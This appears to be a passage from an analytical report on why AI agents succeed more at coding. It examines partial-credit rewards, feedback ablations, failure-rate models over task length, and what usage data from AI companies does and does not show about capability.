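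Wang and colleagues identify a related problem, which is that easy tests greatly outnumber hard ones. In TACO, a collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests easily on 53% of the problems before training. Their method, VeRPO, adds up a weight for each test that a program passes:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of attempts that pass test $j$, and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests that are about as easy as test $j$. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight hard tests get, and $\delta$ is a small number that keeps the division stable.

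Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. Program A passes only the nine easy tests, and program B passes the hard test and seven easy ones. A scores higher on the simple share of tests passed, 0.9 to 0.8. Even with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at zero, VeRPO gives each easy test a weight of about 1/9 and the hard test a weight of 1, so B scores higher, 1.78 to 1.

When the model could revise its program up to three times, VeRPO beat the pass-or-fail reward by an average of 3.1 points on six benchmarks. The largest gain was on contest problems from Codeforces, where the score rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. VeRPO also changes other parts of the training, and without partial credit it still scored 34.7% on Codeforces, so partial credit accounts for about 5.7 of the 8.8 points. Rewarding the model simply for the share of tests it passed, without VeRPO's other changes, gave a score of 29.4%.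 Partial credit can therefore help, but both studies found that this simple version is no better than pass-or-fail, and sometimes worse.

Developers can also reward a failed program for how far it gets. In *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an attempt gets a reward of −0.05 if it contains no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes, and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. A correct program is rewarded with at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. After this training, Qwen3-32B wrote correct programs for 54.6% of 306 test tasks, compared with 11.1% before training and 50.0% after training with a reward for correctness alone. With only 306 tasks, chance could easily account for the gap between 54.6% and 50.0%.

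Removing the stages for failed programs, while still rewarding speed, lowered the result to 39.5%. Removing either of two small bonuses for speed also lowered it to about 40%, so the first drop may not be strong evidence for the stages. Results may vary a lot from run to run. Jing and colleagues accept that these comparisons can't establish that any one part of the reward is necessary.

Partial credit may matter more for agents that work on long software projects, where a test at the end gives a careful attempt with one mistake the same reward as a hopeless attempt. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that agents learned more efficiently and performed better when training included finer scores from a model that judges attempts without running the code. Such a model can misjudge attempts, but so can the test suites, many of which were written by language models.

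### Removing feedback while agents work

These training experiments don't measure how much feedback helps an agent while it works. The 2026 study of METR's tasks found no clear advantage for tasks with diagnostic feedback, and in occupational ratings, feedback density and verifiability are almost impossible to separate. An ablation, which removes one component and measures the change, is a more direct test.

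*CheckerBench* (2026) compares agents that could see the output of their code during a task with agents that could not. Its 300 tasks ask an agent to write a checker, a program that scans source code for a particular kind of bug. In the version without output, the agent could still ask to build and run its checker, but it received a neutral receipt instead of the real results. The rate of false positives rose from 2 in 78 (about 3%) to 16 in 64 (25%), as we would expect if agents normally use the output to find and remove false alarms. But the researchers ran the two versions on different dates, with different context limits and different isolation of the agent's tools, and they warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any component.

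Wang and colleagues report scores for Qwen3-8B before training it further. With one attempt, the model solved 16% of the hard problems in BigCodeBench, which require calls to many software libraries. When it could see the results of running its code and revise the code up to three times, it solved 42%. On Codeforces problems, the same change raised its score only from 21% to 23%.

The difference between the two benchmarks probably reflects what the feedback contains. An error message about a misused library function often shows what to change, whereas a wrong answer to a contest problem gives little hint of the right algorithm. The Codeforces result suggests that extra attempts alone don't help much there, but they could account for some of the gain on BigCodeBench. The process stopped as soon as a program passed, and the feedback came from the same tests that graded the program, so the conditions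 were more favorable than in most real work.

A better experiment would give every agent the same number of attempts and vary only the feedback after each one. Some agents would see full error messages, some only "pass" or "fail", and some nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the error details help, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps to know whether an attempt passed.

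### A constant rate of failure

If errors build up steadily, dividing a job into short steps may not help much. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person would take. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

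Under this model, a one-hour task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Splitting a task into short steps helps only if something else happens between them, such as a check that catches mistakes. In the 20-step example, noticing errors and retrying extends the agent's half-life from about 7 steps to 69.

Ord found that his curve fits METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. His curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The fit is weak evidence of bad recovery, because an agent that catches most of its errors produces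 a curve of the same shape with a longer half-life.

People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks that take an hour and a half. With that half-life, the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord changed his mind about AI agents in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, which can be written as

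$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k=1$ this is the original model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With $k=0.6$, the agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%, but on only 63% of half-hour tasks instead of 71%.

Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose an agent's half-life is four hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, its success rate on two-hour tasks would be 55% squared, or 30%. The actual rate is 38%, because the agent still succeeds on most of the easy tasks.

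*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates by length can't establish that the failure rate falls within tasks, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In the example above, both happen 38% of the time. Two successes at the one-hour task would be less likely than one at the two-hour task if the rate falls, and more likely if it rises.

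When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are instead a harder kind of task, the rate could appear to rise when it doesn't. Separating these possibilities would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

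### Task length outside software

The evidence on length from other kinds of work is mixed. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated environment from Meta in which an AI assistant talks a person, played by a second AI model, through physical tasks such as clearing up broken glass in a kitchen. The assistant sees what the person sees, and a program judges success from where the objects end up.

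The researchers measured the length of each of 120 tasks by counting the actions in a reference solution, so an assistant's unnecessary actions could not make a task look longer. They then rescaled length from 0 to 1 within each of six families of 20 tasks so that differences between families would not affect the result. Across eight assistants and six families, 45 of the 48 curves of success against length sloped downward. On average, success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58 points.

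The 45 falling curves are weaker evidence than 45 independent results would be, because all eight assistants attempted the same tasks. The researchers do not claim that length causes failure, since longer tasks may also involve more searching, more objects or stricter safety rules. They also had to reconstruct some of the results from saved records.

Another comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating the number of steps. The researchers froze each scene at the point where the assistant had to respond and asked a single question about it. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 45% of these questions correctly for guidance tasks and 65% for planning tasks, but completed only 20% of the full guidance tasks and 25% of the full planning tasks. On decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgment, it scored higher on the full version (85%) than on the frozen questions (70%). Part of the gap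 on the longer tasks may come from grading, since a frozen guidance question required only the next useful instruction, while the full task required every object to end up in the right state.

In *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), longer tasks were not harder. The system uses AI agents to build tasks in finance, law, energy and medicine from public documents. Each task has a list of items, and an answer passes only if it gets every item right. Across tasks with between 5 and more than 20 items, the combined pass rate of six models stayed between 33% and 40%. By contrast, if the items were independent and models got each one right 95% of the time, the pass rate would fall from 77% with five items to 36% with 20. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to particular judgments, such as which definition or version of the data applies.

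Length here is the number of scored items, which may have little to do with how long the work takes. The system also discards the candidate tasks predicted to be easiest and makes others harder. If many of the easy tasks were short, removing them would hide an effect of length.

### Tasks with only some of the properties

VADE's finance tasks have a final check but little feedback along the way, because an analyst can't run a test on a conclusion. In one task, the models had to decide whether a 33% rise in a bank's allowance for bad loans meant that its loans had become riskier. All six correctly concluded that it didn't, since total lending had grown by 39%, but each then added a claim that the documents don't support. Nothing alerted them to the mistake during the task.

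The final check was still useful for training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on attempts that had passed the check on 400 finance tasks. The model's pass rate rose from 6.7% to 21.3% on new tasks from the same system, and from 29.6% to 51.9% on a separate public benchmark. As in the FORM experiment, both the check and the examples it selected contributed to the gain.

InteractiveWorld has an exact final check and gives the assistant feedback after every action, in the form of new images. Even so, the best of 12 models completed only 41.7% of the tasks. In at least 70% of each model's failures, the first mistake was in perception or memory, so the models often misread or forgot the feedback. Compiler errors arrive as text, often with a line number, which may be one reason feedback helps more in software.

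Formal proofs would allow a cleaner test. Two groups of agents could attempt the same theorems in Lean, with one group seeing Lean's messages as it works and the other seeing them only after submitting a complete proof. Any difference in success would come from the feedback during the task.

Games can have the opposite problem, where the running score is misleading. A chess program can count the value of captured pieces after every move, but a player who takes the opponent's queen may be checkmated five moves later. Rewarding captures would give a model far more frequent feedback than rewarding wins, but could teach it to take the queen even when doing so loses the game.

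## What usage data says about capability

AI companies also publish data on what people use their models for, and in some of these datasets coding's share of usage is much larger than its share of the economy. Usage depends on who the users are as well as on how well the AI performs, and programmers took up AI early, so coding's large share doesn't necessarily mean that AI is best at coding.

### What goes into usage

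The number of times people use AI for a kind of work $d$ in a week is

$$U_d=N_d\,a_d\,f_d$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of people who do the work, $a_d$ is the share of them who have adopted AI, and $f_d$ is how often each adopter tries it. Performance affects usage through $a_d$ and $f_d$, because people are more likely to adopt a tool that works and to keep using it. Multiplying usage by the success rate gives the number of successful uses.

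Suppose two occupations each have a million workers, AI succeeds on 70% of tasks in both, and every adopter uses it ten times a week. If 60% of workers adopt it in the first occupation and 20% in the second, the first produces 6 million uses a week and the second 2 million. Successful uses also differ by a factor of three, at 4.2 million and 1.4 million. Someone who saw only these totals might think AI was much better at the first occupation's work.

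*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs, but their tasks account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52% of enterprise use. Per worker, consumer use is about 13 times as high for these tasks as for those of all other occupations. If computing workers were three times as likely as other workers to have adopted AI, a factor of about 4.5 would remain unexplained. Better AI performance on computing tasks could explain part of it, but so could programmers working at a computer all day. The data also count students' and hobbyists' requests for code as computing work.

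Consumers and enterprises use the same family of models, so the gap between 32% and 52% must come mostly from differences in customers and products, not from the models' underlying ability.

### Coding's share on different platforms

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer app, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matched each one to an O\*NET task. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) repeated this with newer data. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also classified conversations by their main output, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code. The conversations came from ordinary chat and from Cowork, an agent product.

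OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify messages by purpose and covered only consumer accounts.

| Platform | Period | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Computing and mathematical tasks | 34% |
| Claude API | November 2025 | Computing and mathematical tasks | 46% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Computing and mathematical tasks | 35% |
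| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Code or other technical output | About 17% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |

The ChatGPT figure is about an eighth of the Claude.ai figure. The models' abilities don't differ nearly enough to explain this gap, so most of it must come from differences in users and definitions. The definition alone can halve the share. In the June edition, computing and mathematical tasks make up about 30% of Claude usage, but only a sixth of conversations produced code or similar output. Someone who asks what an error message means is probably doing a computing task, but gets an explanation rather than code.

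Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot used roughly 200,000 conversations from 2024 to score how applicable AI is to each occupation, on a scale from zero to one. It found mostly information work but doesn't provide a comparable share. Microsoft sells a separate product for programmers, GitHub Copilot, so much of its customers' coding would not appear in these conversations. Yin and Ogut find that the chatbot's users resemble the US workforce more closely than Claude's users do.

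API figures can also overstate coding's share of usage, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, breaks a job into many small API requests and the Index labels each one separately. An hour of coding can therefore count many times, while an hour discussing a contract in the consumer app may count once.

Matching conversations to tasks also introduces errors. Yin and Ogut describe research by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to the task of editing written material, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task. In a survey of workers, the most common 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in conversation data.

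Coding's share of usage can fall while AI gets better at coding. On Claude.ai, it fell from a peak of 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November, while Anthropic released stronger coding models. Anthropic attributes later changes in the app's mix of uses partly to programmers moving to Claude Code and partly to an influx of casual users, who asked about sports, shopping and home maintenance.

### Who adopts early

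In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, close to those occupations' share of usage. This suggests that coding's share is large mainly because many computing workers signed up, and that they don't use Claude much more than other users do. The comparison is rough, because the survey left out infrequent users and people bring tasks from outside their own occupation. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

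Businesses show a similar pattern. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. A firm counts as a user however few of its employees use AI, so the gap in adoption among workers could be larger or smaller.

*Who Delegates to AI?* examines a more deliberate kind of adoption, using about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub. Each file contains instructions for an AI agent to carry out a particular kind of work. The researchers compared the files' descriptions with O\*NET tasks and ranked occupations by average similarity. Computer programmers ranked first, followed by software testers and management analysts.

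This ranking correlated at 0.56 with the RL Feasibility Index but only 0.26 with a measure of Claude usage. To explain the difference, the researchers argue that writing a skill file takes effort, so people do it only where AI is reliable, whereas typing a question into a chatbot takes almost no effort.

The difference between the correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Low scores for physical work in both rankings raise the first correlation. The usage measure is at or near zero for at least half of all occupations, so it can't rank them meaningfully, which lowers the second correlation. People who publish files on GitHub are also mostly technical, as the researchers acknowledge.

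Comparing usage with working time within a single profession can reduce the effect of adoption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis takes up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time but accounted for 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions. Data analysis is overrepresented by a factor of 1.2 in Claude and 1.7 in Claude Code, far less than the factor of 13 for computing across the economy. Even within the profession, though, researchers who analyze the most data may use AI the most.

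### Success rates from conversations

Success rates should be better evidence of capability than the amount of use, but they also depend on how hard the requests are. For the January edition, Claude read conversations and judged that it had done what the user wanted in 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests for help with everyday life. The software requests were harder, however, and Claude estimated that they would take a professional an average of 3.3 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for the personal ones. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that AI is worse at coding than at personal errands.

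Adjusting for task length would help, but its effect depends on the product. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours, crossing 50% at around 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell more slowly, and Anthropic's fitted line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation divide long tasks into smaller steps and correct mistakes along the way. The 19-hour figure therefore describes what a person and Claude can do together.

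In the February data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Comparing people doing the same tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points. Anthropic can't tell how much of the gap comes from practice, because people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude. Whatever the cause, if programmers signed up earlier than lawyers, coding would have a somewhat higher success rate than legal work even if Claude were equally good at both.

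Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a stricter standard to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a "verified success" only if Claude judges it successful and the record contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. This standard favors checkable work. Software tests don't apply to a legal memo, so even a well-written one counts only if the user says it was what they wanted.

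Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related occupations and 29% for everyone else. The rate of at least partial success was almost equal, at 89% and 88%. Low use of coding agents outside software is therefore not evidence that the agents fail for other professions. This resembles the example of two occupations with equal success and unequal adoption, although the lawyers and managers who chose to try a coding agent are probably not typical of their professions.

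### Tasks that people stop bringing

People choose which tasks to give an AI, and they tend to stop giving it the ones it fails at. Suppose half of a profession's tasks are easy for AI, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%. The true average is 60%. If users stop giving the AI four-fifths of the hard tasks, the records will contain five easy tasks for every hard one, and the observed success rate will be 80%.

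If a better model then succeeds on 60% of the hard tasks, and users start bringing all of them again, the true average rises to 75%. But the observed rate falls from 80% to 75%, so the better model looks worse. Anthropic likewise says that a new model may not raise the success rate in its own data, because people respond by giving it harder work.

Observed success can also be too low, because people who can do easy tasks quickly themselves may bring only the hard ones to the AI. Controlling for the type of task doesn't solve the problem, because users also select within a type. "Fix errors in software" can mean correcting a typo or finding a fault that a team has failed to find for weeks. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for more expert users. If novices stop trying such tasks, later data will contain fewer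 of their failures.

### Simulating the missing tasks

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, try to cover work that people don't bring to AI. For each O\*NET task, a language model plays a worker, lists the steps and estimates how long each takes. It then reads a chatbot's response to a realistic request and estimates how much time the chatbot would save on each step. In one example, a programmer would save 25 of the 45 minutes needed to outline an algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 minutes needed to review existing code. The researchers run the simulation three times and take the median saving.

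The simulation predicts that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks, but 79.4% of those tasks had little or no Claude usage in Anthropic's data. Of the 2,017 tasks with noticeable usage, 73.3% had predicted savings that large, compared with roughly 40% of all tasks. People therefore tend to use Claude where the simulation predicts that it helps, but they use it little or not at all for most such tasks.

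Wan and colleagues attribute the unused potential mainly to slow adoption, since firms need new workflows and skills before they can benefit from a general-purpose technology. Their examples include online merchants calculating revenue and architects administering construction contracts. In the simulation, physical work is the most common obstacle to savings on other tasks. Other obstacles include live interaction, privacy rules and company software that a chatbot can't reach. Privacy and software access are limits on deployment more than on what the model can do, but they reduce usage just as poor performance does.

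Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of low usage. A task needed at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai, or one conversation in 40,000, to count as used. A task in a small occupation could miss this threshold even if every worker had adopted AI, because $N_d$ is so small. Some workers may also use another company's chatbot.

Wan and colleagues checked which skills matter most in occupations where AI could save at least half the time on many tasks. The importance of programming had a correlation of only 0.09 with this kind of exposure in the simulation, compared with 0.52 when a language model rated tasks against a fixed list of AI capabilities. The simulation may understate AI's strength at coding, because the simulated workers had a chatbot and not an agent that could run and test code. A language model also estimated the time savings, and nobody has checked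 them against real workers on most of these tasks.

### When adoption improves capability

Usage is also hard to interpret because it can make AI better. Early users pay for the tools, which gives the company money and a reason to improve them. They report bugs, and where their settings or contracts allow it, their sessions can become training data. Programmers' sessions are especially useful for training because the passing tests and saved changes that Anthropic used to verify success could also help a company choose good examples.

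AI companies' own staff are among the heaviest users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. An engineer at an AI company who finds a fault in a coding agent may work near someone who can fix it, a connection that nurses and architects don't have.

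A simple model shows how this could create a difference in capability between two equally tractable kinds of work:

$$s_{d,t+1}=s_{d,t}+\kappa\,a_{d,t}$$

Here $s_{d,t}$ is the success rate in year $t$, and $\kappa$ is the yearly improvement that full adoption would bring. Suppose AI starts with a 40% success rate in both occupations from the first example, and $\kappa$ is 0.2. If adoption stays at 60% in one occupation and 20% in the other, their success rates rise to 64% and 48% after two years. The gap grows faster if better performance also attracts more users.

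After those two years, AI really would be better at the work with more usage, but only because more people had used it for that work. Usage is also a poor stand-in for developer targeting in a regression, because it partly results from AI's success at the task.

Nobody appears to have measured how strong this loop is. A company could do so by giving free access to randomly chosen professions, then checking whether its next model improved more on their work than on the work of similar professions without it. Usage of the existing model would also be informative, because if a model doesn't change after release, any later growth in its use must come from cheaper access, better software around it, or people learning what it can do.
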